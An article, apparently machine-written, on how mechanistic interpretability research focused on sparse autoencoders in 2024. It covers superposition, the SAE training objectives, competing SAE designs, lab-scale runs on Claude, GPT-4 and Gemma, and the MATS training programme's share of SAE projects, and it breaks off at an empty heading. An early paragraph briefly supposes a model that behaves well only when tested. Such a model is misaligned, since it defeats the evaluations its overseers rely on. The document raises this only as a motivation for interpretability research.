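# How mechanistic interpretability concentrated on sparse autoencoders in 2024

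## Mechanistic interpretability before the turn to sparse autoencoders

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. It is one branch of interpretability, the wider effort to understand what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. During 2024 much of the branch turned to a single technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. A figure for SAE work, mechanistic interpretability or interpretability as a whole is therefore a poor guide to the size of the other two.

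Interest in mechanistic interpretability predates the term. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it from 1980s work on how networks spread a concept over several units, through the edge detectors that researchers found in image models in 2014, to a research programme on "circuits" that began in 2020. Much of the recent work is motivated by safety. Tests of a model's outputs may miss a model that behaves well only when tested, and researchers hope to catch such cases by examining the model's internal workings.

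### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer changes the list, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate numbers are called activations. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, a layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose units are called neurons. Heads and MLPs read from and add to a running total called the residual stream.

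Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and watch what the network does. The difficulty is working out what the recorded values mean.

Researchers usually describe what a model represents in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, often as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed combination of neurons, or sometimes a single neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, described neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fire on a curved edge at one orientation. As the image rotates, one neuron gradually stops firing and the neuron for the next orientation starts. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, provide an example that doesn't depend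 on a single neuron. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", as if gender had its own direction. Features have been hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and used the one that treats a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They warned against settling on any of the three too early.

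Many neurons don't correspond to a single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make a network much harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues noted that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one connection between them represents 25 connections between meanings.

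Superposition is the leading explanation for why single neurons often respond to several unrelated features. It is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

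When five features are represented as the arms of a regular pentagon, neighbouring arms are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is fully on, a reading along either neighbouring arm gives about 0.31, and a reading along either far arm gives about −0.81, even though those features are absent. This false signal is called interference. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the −0.81 readings, and subtracting a constant first can remove the 0.31 readings too, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this kind of filtering also shrinks the real values. If features seldom occur together, interference seldom accumulates, and representing more features than there are dimensions is worthwhile. The benefit is greater in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

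It was uncertain how far this carried over to real models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. InceptionV1 offered suggestive evidence, since one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) reports later findings that some features have a more complex geometry than a single direction. In 2023, superposition was a well-motivated hypothesis with a good demonstration in small models, and the case for SAEs relied heavily on it.

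### The methods in use by 2023

Circuit analysis looks for a circuit, a set of connected model components that together carry out a behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector combines window detectors at the top of its field of view with wheel detectors at the bottom. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger circuit of 26 attention heads, which the language model GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. When the researchers disabled this last group, backup heads took over its job. The explanation also failed the hardest of the researchers' own tests. The parts of this circuit were whole attention heads, whereas circuits in the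 sense of Olah and colleagues are made of features. Researchers could not map a circuit of that kind in a language model without a way to find its features first.

Probing tests whether a known property is present in a model's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations with labelled examples. For instance, a probe might read parts of speech from the activations of a model trained to judge whether a review is favourable. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that it does not show that the model uses it. The researcher also has to choose the property and supply the labels.

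Work on toy models, such as the five-feature network, studies systems small enough for the experimenter to know the right answer.

The fourth line of work, interpretable architectures, tried to design or train models so that each neuron would respond to a single concept. Anthropic's attempts included a new activation function, the softmax linear unit, which *Circuits Updates* (2024) later described as the wrong approach. Bricken and colleagues went further and trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

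Bricken and colleagues explained why with a small calculation. Suppose that four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, that each predicts a different next token, and that the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. They concluded that architectural changes could not produce language models in which every neuron represents a single feature. The remaining option was to leave the model unchanged and separate its features afterwards.

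### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning is a family of methods that represent data as sparse sums of learned directions, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. It dates back to vision research in the 1990s. It suits superposition because, if activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, dictionary learning should recover that set. However, it must infer a long list of coefficients from a shorter list of activations, a problem with no known efficient exact solution.

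An SAE is an approximation that takes little compute. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical algorithms, then chose the SAE because it could handle billions of examples and was about as powerful as a layer of the model itself. A stronger algorithm might have found patterns in the activations that the model could not use.

To train one, a researcher runs the model over a large body of text and records the activations at one place, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Call one recorded vector x. The SAE first encodes it:

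f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

Each row of the matrix W_e is a pattern. The encoder measures how well x matches each pattern, adds an adjustable constant from b_e, and replaces negative results with zero. The entries of f are the activations of the SAE's latents. A latent is one unit of an SAE, and it may or may not match a concept a person would recognise. (Many papers call latents "features", which takes the match for granted.) The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

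x′ = W_d f + b_d

Each latent owns one column of W_d, a direction in the model's activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds up the results. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of constants to make the following loss small, on average, over all the recorded vectors:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_d,i‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that sums the latents' activations, each weighted by the length of its decoder direction, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the weighting, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

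The case of a single latent shows why the penalty produces zeros. Let its decoder direction have length 1, and let a be the amount along that direction that the other latents leave unexplained. If the latent takes the value f, this part of the loss is (a − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, or at zero when a is smaller than λ/2. If the penalty were λf² instead, the minimum would be at f = a/(1 + λ), which is smaller than a but still above zero whenever a is positive.

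The drawback, by the same formula, is that weak but real contributions disappear and strong ones come out too small by λ/2. Anthropic listed this shrinkage among the things it still had to improve, and researchers designed later SAEs to reduce it.

Researchers have to work out what each latent responds to after training, because the loss includes no term for meaning. They can read the passages that activate the latent most, or ask a language model for a description and check how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other passages.

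### A worked example

In April 2024 Anthropic published results from several small training runs and asked readers to treat them like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. Three of the runs trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Each autoencoder had 131,072 latents and trained on about 820 million activation vectors (200,000 steps of 4,096 each).

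| λ | Latents active per input | Normalised error | Cross-entropy loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

At λ = 5, the default Anthropic suggested, about 33 latents are active on average for each token's activation vector, or one in every 4,000. With normalised error defined in the usual way, the SAE's squared error is about 16% of the variation in the activations.

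The last column shows whether the missing part affects the model's predictions. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The researcher replaces the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction, runs the rest of the model, and measures how much the loss rises. Bricken and colleagues compared that rise with the rise from setting the activations to zero. A figure of 90.4% recovered means that using the reconstruction raises the loss by 9.6% as much as using zeros would.

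The percentage can make the result look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream severely damages a model's predictions. In a hypothetical model whose loss rises from 3 to 10 when the residual stream is zeroed, a recovery of 90.4% would mean a loss of about 3.67. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, would then be about 39, compared with 20 normally.

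The SAE with λ = 2 damages the model's predictions less than half as much as the one with λ = 10, but explaining an input means reading about 82 latents instead of about nine. The λ = 10 SAE also leaves out a quarter of the variation. These figures don't determine which SAE is best. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, varied the penalty in the same way and found a smooth trade-off with no bend in the curve, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. Anthropic picked the value that it judged to give the most useful latents for its later analyses.

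### The two papers of autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, following up an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, open language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and a training run took less than an hour on one graphics processor. In the early layers, a language model could describe their latents far better than single dimensions of the residual stream or directions found by older statistical methods, but the advantage had almost gone by the final layer. On the Mary-and-John task, they could shift the model's answer by editing fewer latents than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Replacing the smaller model's layer 2 activations with their reconstruction raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. In October,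 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and no neuron did anything similar. One of the authors, rating blind, gave the latents a median score of 12, on a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable, and the neurons a median of 0. The SAE recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. Both papers had solid evidence that latents were easier to describe than neurons or residual stream dimensions, in models far smaller than commercial systems, but weaker evidence about how much of a model's computation the latents captured.

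## Laboratories commit teams and compute, October 2023 to late 2024

The papers of autumn 2023 did not show whether SAEs would work on a model of commercial size. Only an organisation with such a model and plenty of compute could test this. By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each trained SAEs with at least a million latents on models much larger than those of 2023, and all three measured progress in much the same way.

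### A field of about fifty jobs

In April 2024 Anthropic informally estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Its own interpretability team had 17 people, about a third of that number. The team had hired ten people during 2023 and expected to grow substantially through 2024 and into 2025. The estimate covers all mechanistic interpretability work, not only SAEs. Anthropic's 17 were not all working on SAEs either, since its main interpretability teams worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits, and a smaller group worked on interpretable architectures.

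Ten hires are a fifth of all the positions in the estimate. In a field that small, a student could hardly choose a speciality before looking for an employer. It made more sense to learn what Anthropic, the largest employer, was working on, and its monthly research updates made that easy. Many applicants probably had little else to go on. In an undated recruiting thread, Anthropic said that most of its team had come from other fields, such as physics, neuroscience and software engineering.

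When Anthropic invited engineers to apply for a research engineer role, it described two technical problems from its latest research. The first, shuffling data across many machines, came from training SAEs. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper on the Pythia models, was contributing to Anthropic's updates by April 2024. People deciding what to study could see that SAE work might lead to a job.

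Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had also chosen to focus on SAEs, though it would change course in 2025. In April 2024 it said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do further basic science on them. Its update, inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates, included tests of Anthropic's suggestions. One was "ghost grads", an extra term in the loss meant to revive latents that had stopped activating. The researchers found that it did worse than the older remedy of reinitialising those latents during training, and that it became competitive only after they modified it. They adopted only one of the improvements listed in Anthropic's February update, an optimiser setting. The team was testing Anthropic's ideas rather than simply copying them, but this doesn't explain why it had picked SAEs in the first place.

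That update gave no team size, and author lists are only a rough guide to one. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind's largest SAE project of the year, had ten authors, six of whom had also worked on both of the laboratory's papers on new SAE designs. OpenAI's main contribution, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), came from its Superalignment Interpretability team and had nine authors. Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the previous month. Anthropic's counterpart, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), had 26 authors. The three lists add up to 45 names, close to Anthropic's estimate for the whole field. They almost certainly include people whose main work lay elsewhere, because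 Anthropic's list is longer than its entire interpretability team had been a month earlier.

### One plot and three designs

In the worked example above, each step towards fewer active latents brought a larger error. The three SAEs trace a curve when their error is plotted against the number of active latents, which researchers call L0. A new design is an improvement if its whole curve lies below the old one, with a smaller error at every level of sparsity. Some groups plot the rise in the language model's loss instead of the error.

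This plot requires no human raters or labelled data, so any group that can run an open language model can add a curve and compare its design with others. Anthropic used a closely related number, the SAE's training loss. Because they had a number to minimise, Templeton and colleagues could treat dictionary learning as "a standard machine learning problem" and use small runs to predict how to allocate compute for a large one. Anthropic was generally excited by any change to its training method that consistently lowered the loss by 1%.

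Researchers used the plot to compare three new designs in 2024, which mainly addressed shrinkage. The L1 penalty, the sparsity penalty in the standard loss, causes shrinkage because it lowers strong activations as well as turning off weak ones. Filtering out interference has a similar effect. In the pentagon example, subtracting 0.31 to remove a false reading also cuts a true reading from 1 to 0.69.

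**Gated SAEs.** An encoder does two jobs, since it decides which latents are active and also how active they are. The penalty is useful for the first job and harmful for the second. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore split the encoder in two. Leaving out a constant shift of x, it works as follows:

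gate = 1 where W_g x + b_g > 0, and 0 elsewhere

f = gate × ReLU(W_m x + b_m)

The penalty applies only to the gate. The training algorithm needs a gradient to determine which way to adjust a weight, and a gate that is either 0 or 1 provides none. The researchers therefore penalised the positive part of the gate's reading before it becomes a 0 or a 1. They also added a third term to the loss, which measures how well those readings alone could reconstruct the activations. Without that term, the penalty would tend to close the gates, with little to counteract it.

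The two halves of the encoder share most of their weights, but each training step still takes up to 50% more compute, so the researchers gave the standard SAEs used for comparison 50% more latents. On language models of up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs typically needed half as many active latents for comparable fidelity, and their reconstructions were no longer systematically too small. Raters judged 342 latents without knowing which design each came from. The Gated ones scored slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

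**TopK SAEs.** Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed the penalty. Their encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero, and it trains on squared error alone. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey had proposed such autoencoders in 2013. If k is 32, 32 latents are active on every token, so the researcher no longer has to search for the λ that gives the desired sparsity.

To test for shrinkage, the researchers froze the choice of active latents in a trained SAE and recalculated the values that would best reconstruct the activations. The values rose on average in standard SAEs, as expected if the penalty had held them down, but showed no such tendency in TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two designs, so shrinkage can't have been the standard design's only problem. At the same sparsity, TopK had a smaller error than the standard design and about the same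 error as Gated SAEs. Its drawback is that it gives every token the same number of latents, whether the text is simple or complicated.

**JumpReLU SAEs.** The third design lets the number vary again. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave each latent a threshold θ, which it learns during training. A reading below the threshold becomes zero, and a reading above it passes through unchanged. In the pentagon example, a threshold of 0.4 would remove the false 0.31 and keep the real 1. The loss counts the active latents instead of adding up their activations:

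loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

In the one-latent case, turning the latent on adds λ to the loss and leaving it off adds a². The best choice is therefore to turn it on when a² is greater than λ, and to give it the full value a.

This loss is harder to train because, for a single input, a tiny change in the threshold θ usually makes no difference and so gives no gradient. The average loss over many inputs does change, because some readings lie almost exactly at the threshold. Raising θ a little turns those readings off, which removes a penalty of λ for each one but usually makes the reconstruction worse. The researchers estimated the balance between these two effects from readings in a narrow window around θ and adjusted the threshold accordingly.

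Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested JumpReLU SAEs at several places in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, and called the result a "mild improvement". At any given sparsity, the JumpReLU SAEs were more faithful than Gated ones and as good as TopK ones or slightly better. They also took less compute to train than either. Five raters judged 405 latents and found all three designs about equally interpretable.

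By July 2024, researchers at two companies were testing each new design against the previous ones on the same measures. The newer designs scored better, but it was much less clear that their latents were easier to understand. Both Google DeepMind studies found little or no difference in how understandable the latents were. OpenAI found some evidence of improvement, as simple text patterns captured over one and a half times as much of the activity of TopK latents as of standard ones, with slightly more false positives.

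Researchers had good reasons to be wary of the plot. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an SAE with unlimited latents and only one active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would explain nothing. Anthropic's team tried a different penalty that improved the measurements but made the latents less interpretable, and the team couldn't identify why. The sparsity axis could also mislead. Anthropic found that halving the number of latents and training for twice as long sometimes changed the error by less than 1% but reduced L0 by 30%.

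The researchers who made the plots knew about these problems. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues said it was unclear how well their interpretability ratings tracked usefulness. OpenAI's paper proposed several other measures, including how well single latents matched known properties of text. Sparsity and reconstruction were still the easiest measures to compare, and a clear gain on them was enough for a paper.

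### The large runs

| | Anthropic, May 2024 | OpenAI, June 2024 | Google DeepMind, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 (2B, 9B and 27B) |
| Layers | The middle one | One, five-sixths of the way through | All in 2B and 9B, a few in 27B |
| SAE design | Standard, with L1 penalty | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Latents in the largest SAE | 34 million | 16 million | 1 million |

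Scaling SAEs had been "a major priority" for Anthropic's interpretability team since the autumn, according to Templeton and colleagues. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. An SAE with the same penalty setting had accounted for about 84% with 33 active latents in the four-layer model of the worked example, so the larger model's activations were evidently harder to compress.

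Many of the latents were also dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead latents rose from 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE was therefore eight times the size of the middle one but had a little over four times as many working latents, about 12 million compared with about 2.7 million.

Some of the working latents represented quite abstract properties. One was active on code that performs addition, including a function that adds only by calling another function. The researchers gave Claude a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set this latent to five times its normal maximum. Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and described the function as a sum. Examples like this show that at least some latents affect what the model does, but not how typical such latents are, because the researchers picked them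 out of millions. In a random sample, the latents scored well above the model's neurons on an automated test of interpretability. For 82% of the latents tested, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so researchers could not have found these latents by examining single neurons.

The team also made a small comparison with an older method. For a few properties, it took the examples it had used to find a latent and built a direction from them by subtracting activations. It couldn't interpret these directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. The team acknowledged that the comparison favours SAEs only when a researcher has very few examples. A properly trained linear probe would normally use many more.

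Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a property had its own latent depended largely on how often it occurred in the training text. The team estimated that an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have one for something that occurs once in a billion tokens. Without much more efficient methods, finding all of the model's features in every layer would take far more compute than training the model had.

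OpenAI published its run on GPT-4 two weeks later. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left nearly 15 million working, more than Anthropic had obtained from an SAE twice the size. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues had seen up to 90% of latents die. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones had missed.

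This SAE scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered measure from the worked example. The OpenAI researchers thought this score too generous and added a second measure, which shows much more clearly how much was missing. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

The researchers also looked for known properties by finding the single latent that best predicted the answer to each of 61 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment. The best latents beat the best single dimensions of the residual stream, but this is a weak comparison because an ordinary linear probe can use all the dimensions at once. OpenAI's announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), described the latents as "oft-interpretable", while the researchers conceded in the paper that many of the latents' activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a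 single meaning well enough.

Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that SAEs needed better methods and more scale, and they had some evidence for this. Larger SAEs covered rarer properties and generally did better on OpenAI's measures. But OpenAI also found that a larger language model needs a larger SAE to reach the same error, and that adding latents helps less when the language model is larger. The compute required would keep rising as language models grew.

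Outside the large companies, few people could do this kind of work. Training a linear probe takes little compute, but training a full set of SAEs for a modern model takes a lot, and outsiders had no access to the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet or GPT-4. OpenAI released code and SAEs for smaller open models. Lieberum and colleagues went much further with Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The main release has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap. The collection has more than 2,000 SAEs if versions at different levels of sparsity are counted separately.

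The collection covers the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of the two smaller models. Most earlier SAEs for modern models had covered only the residual stream at a single layer. The broader coverage was intended to let researchers trace circuits in terms of latents, which requires SAEs at all of the many layers a circuit runs through.

Training the SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. An SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activation vectors on eight of Google's TPU chips. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. The activations for that many tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes of disk space, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, 200 times as much.

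Google DeepMind trained the SAEs and released them under a permissive licence, with a tutorial and an interactive demonstration, so that others did not have to repeat the work. From August 2024, a student with modest equipment could download an SAE for any layer of Gemma 2 9B and start studying its latents the same day. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, with which Google extended the collection to its newer Gemma 3 models in 2025.

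## Training programmes: MATS and the supply of new researchers

Free SAEs made it cheaper to start, but newcomers still needed someone to teach them the methods and suggest a project. Many people entering AI safety found both at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which pairs new researchers with senior mentors. MATS was involved in the SAE work from early on. It includes the September 2023 paper on the Pythia models among its own research and names one of the paper's authors, Hoagy Cunningham, as a fellow. Another author, Lee Sharkey, returned as a mentor that winter.

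### Mentors first

According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS chose the mentors for its fifth cohort first, then chose scholars to the mentors' specifications. It did this mainly because it thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Funding was also a reason, since the number of scholars MATS could afford depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors.

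Prospective mentors applied through a form, and MATS's executives considered how much the research might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda, and whether the work might open up a new approach. They also considered the mentor's experience, what the mentor would otherwise be doing, and the effect on the wider field. Relying on trusted experts tends to favour research that is already well regarded. The interest in new approaches counters that tendency, and MATS said it wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

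MATS couldn't afford as many scholars as its mentors wanted, so it gave places to the mentors for whom it thought one more scholar would add the most. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a newer one got any. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, had 10 of the 63 scholars.

MATS received 429 applications and accepted about 15%, but acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. Most mentors screened applicants with demanding questions on their own subject. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress, so they had all done some work in the field before MATS made a decision. Nanda kept this approach the following summer. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reproduces a comment in which Nanda explained that admission to the stream (a mentor's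 group of scholars) depended heavily on a work task and involved no interviews.

Mentors most commonly shaped their scholars' research, and some assigned topics or offered a list to choose from. A mentor's interests could therefore affect who applied, who got in and what they worked on.

Nanda's stream had its own training phase, which ran remotely from 20 November to 22 December 2023. Nanda admitted 30 people. In the first three weeks they watched Nanda do research and attended lectures on the core techniques and on SAEs. They read *Toy Models of Superposition*, *Towards Monosemanticity* and the paper on the Mary-and-John circuit, and discussed whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. They then worked in pairs on a short research project, and Nanda chose ten of them for the research phase, based mainly on those projects. The successful pairs continued the same work in Berkeley.

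Nanda's curriculum covered SAEs within about two months of Anthropic publishing *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. Ten trainees continued to the research phase, but the same introduction to SAEs was also available to the 20 who did not and to 14 people who audited the training knowing they couldn't continue.

### How much of the cohort worked on interpretability

MATS reported that interpretability of all kinds made up 44% of scholars' research in the winter cohort. Interpretability took up the whole first day of the closing symposium and featured in 52% of the presentations, while mechanistic interpretability featured in 37%. The 52% figure may be higher than the 44% figure because a talk can feature interpretability without being mainly about it. These figures don't show how many projects were about SAEs.

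In the previous cohort, about a third of projects were on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, and about a fifth were on mechanistic interpretability, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*. The best winter figure to compare with that fifth is the 37% of talks on mechanistic interpretability, though it is a share of talks rather than projects. If projects and talks were spread evenly over the scholars, the number working on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 12 of 60 to about 23 of 63.

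SAEs probably explain only part of that rise. Nanda's training began on 20 November, so MATS must have recruited him, and probably most of the other mentors, by around the time of the two autumn papers. Interest in mechanistic interpretability was already growing when SAEs became its most prominent method.

Twenty-three scholars would also be nearly half the number of people working full-time on mechanistic interpretability the following spring, which Anthropic estimated at about 50. MATS made a similar comparison for AI safety as a whole. Its cohort of about 60 scholars was equal to about 12% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers, and Rocket and colleagues worried that backing too many mentors with one style of research "might unintentionally steer the composition" of the field. MATS had proportionally more influence in mechanistic interpretability, which was a much smaller field.

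MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability had been "relatively over-represented" in the cohort. It intended to reduce the field's share of the next cohort and take on more work on evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are) and control (ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do).

### A smaller share of a larger programme

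A reader commented under the retrospective that the next cohort still seemed to have many interpretability mentors. A MATS organiser replied with targets for Summer 2024, under which interpretability would fall from 44% of scholars' research to 35%, and oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%. Interpretability would still be the largest area, and it remained the most popular subject among the 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors in the data.

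The 35% target covered all interpretability, but the retrospective had criticised the share of mechanistic interpretability specifically, so MATS could meet the target by dropping other kinds. One of the mentors therefore counted the mechanistic interpretability mentors separately and found 11 out of 39, compared with about 8 out of 23 in the winter. Their share had fallen from about 35% to 28%, although their number had risen. Nanda replied that it was better to count scholars, because mentors took very different numbers of them.

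The programme was also growing, and in Summer 2024 it supported about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. If shares of research roughly match shares of people, the number of interpretability scholars would rise from about 28 (44% of 63) to about 32 (35% of 90). MATS could therefore reduce interpretability's share as planned and still train more interpretability researchers than before.

The rest of the discussion was mostly about jobs. Before a careers fair, 23 scholars had told MATS which organisations they wanted to meet, and the three most popular were Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. A commenter who works in AI policy doubted that most scholars could do the most good there. The organiser answered that most of the cohort worked on subjects whose leading teams were at such companies. Nanda also thought the preference reasonable, though he acknowledged that he was biased as a Google DeepMind employee.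 He said that for someone in interpretability, Anthropic was clearly an excellent option, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were decent ones, and the main alternatives were Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and a few academic groups.

The commenter suspected that some people want to join a laboratory because they like its research, while others take up the research because they want to join. The commenter also argued that MATS could not treat its scholars' interests as a given, because it had picked the mentors and set up the selection process that produced those interests.

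The figures on applicant demand are limited evidence because applicants choose from the mentors and subjects that MATS advertises. Many may have named interpretability because Nanda and others were offering it. The potential mentors' preferences are better evidence of demand from outside the programme, since many of these mentors were established researchers with their own agendas. But established researchers can also follow fashions, and neither group was choosing between SAEs and other kinds of interpretability.

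MATS continued to reduce interpretability's share after the summer. It set up an independent advisory board to help choose mentors for its next cohort, which ran from January to March 2025 with about 80 fellows. MATS says it deliberately rebalanced this cohort, with proportionally less interpretability and more evaluations, oversight and control. It had 87 prospective mentors to choose from, who had asked for a total of 223 fellows.

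### Counting the SAE projects

MATS's portfolio figures do not separate SAEs from the rest of interpretability, but its website lists each cohort's papers with their abstracts. The table classifies the papers listed under *Winter 2024*, which covers the winter 2023–24 cohort, and Summer 2024. A paper counts as SAE work if its abstract describes training, changing, testing or relying on SAEs or transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. Any other paper counts as interpretability if it mainly tries to explain what happens inside a model, or tests or reviews methods for doing so.

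| | Winter 2023–24 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers listed | 19 | 35 |
| On SAEs or transcoders | 3 (16%) | 11 (31%) |
| On other interpretability | 6 (32%) | 6 (17%) |
| On anything else | 10 (53%) | 18 (51%) |
| Scholars named on any paper | 32 | 50 |
| Scholars named on SAE or transcoder papers | 6 | 16 |

Interpretability made up just under half of the papers in each cohort. The share of interpretability papers on SAEs and transcoders rose from a third to nearly two-thirds. The number of other interpretability papers stayed at six while the cohort grew by over 40%.

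These numbers are small. If the 26 interpretability papers were shuffled at random between the two cohorts, the winter cohort would get three or fewer SAE papers about 13% of the time. The papers are also not independent, since some share scholars and mentors. The lists alone do not prove an increase, but it is probably real, because the laboratories turned to SAEs over the same months.

The paper lists are also incomplete. The 16 scholars on SAE papers are about a third of those with a listed paper but only 18% of the whole cohort, and the lists don't show what scholars without a listed paper worked on. They also leave out blog posts, which were a common way to publish interpretability work. For example, a forum page of posts tagged *SERI MATS* includes "Self-explaining SAE features" from August 2024, and MATS mentor Alex Turner's website, The Pond, has a July 2024 post on more than 800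 steering vectors, directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. The summer list also includes some work that appeared in 2025. Interpretability's share of that list is well above the 35% target, but MATS may still have met the target, since interpretability projects may have led to papers more often than projects in areas such as governance.

Borderline cases make little difference. *Gradient Routing*, in the winter list, trains a network so that particular abilities end up in particular parts of it. It counts here as a training method, but classifying it as interpretability would only raise the number of other interpretability papers that winter from six to seven.

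### What the SAE papers did

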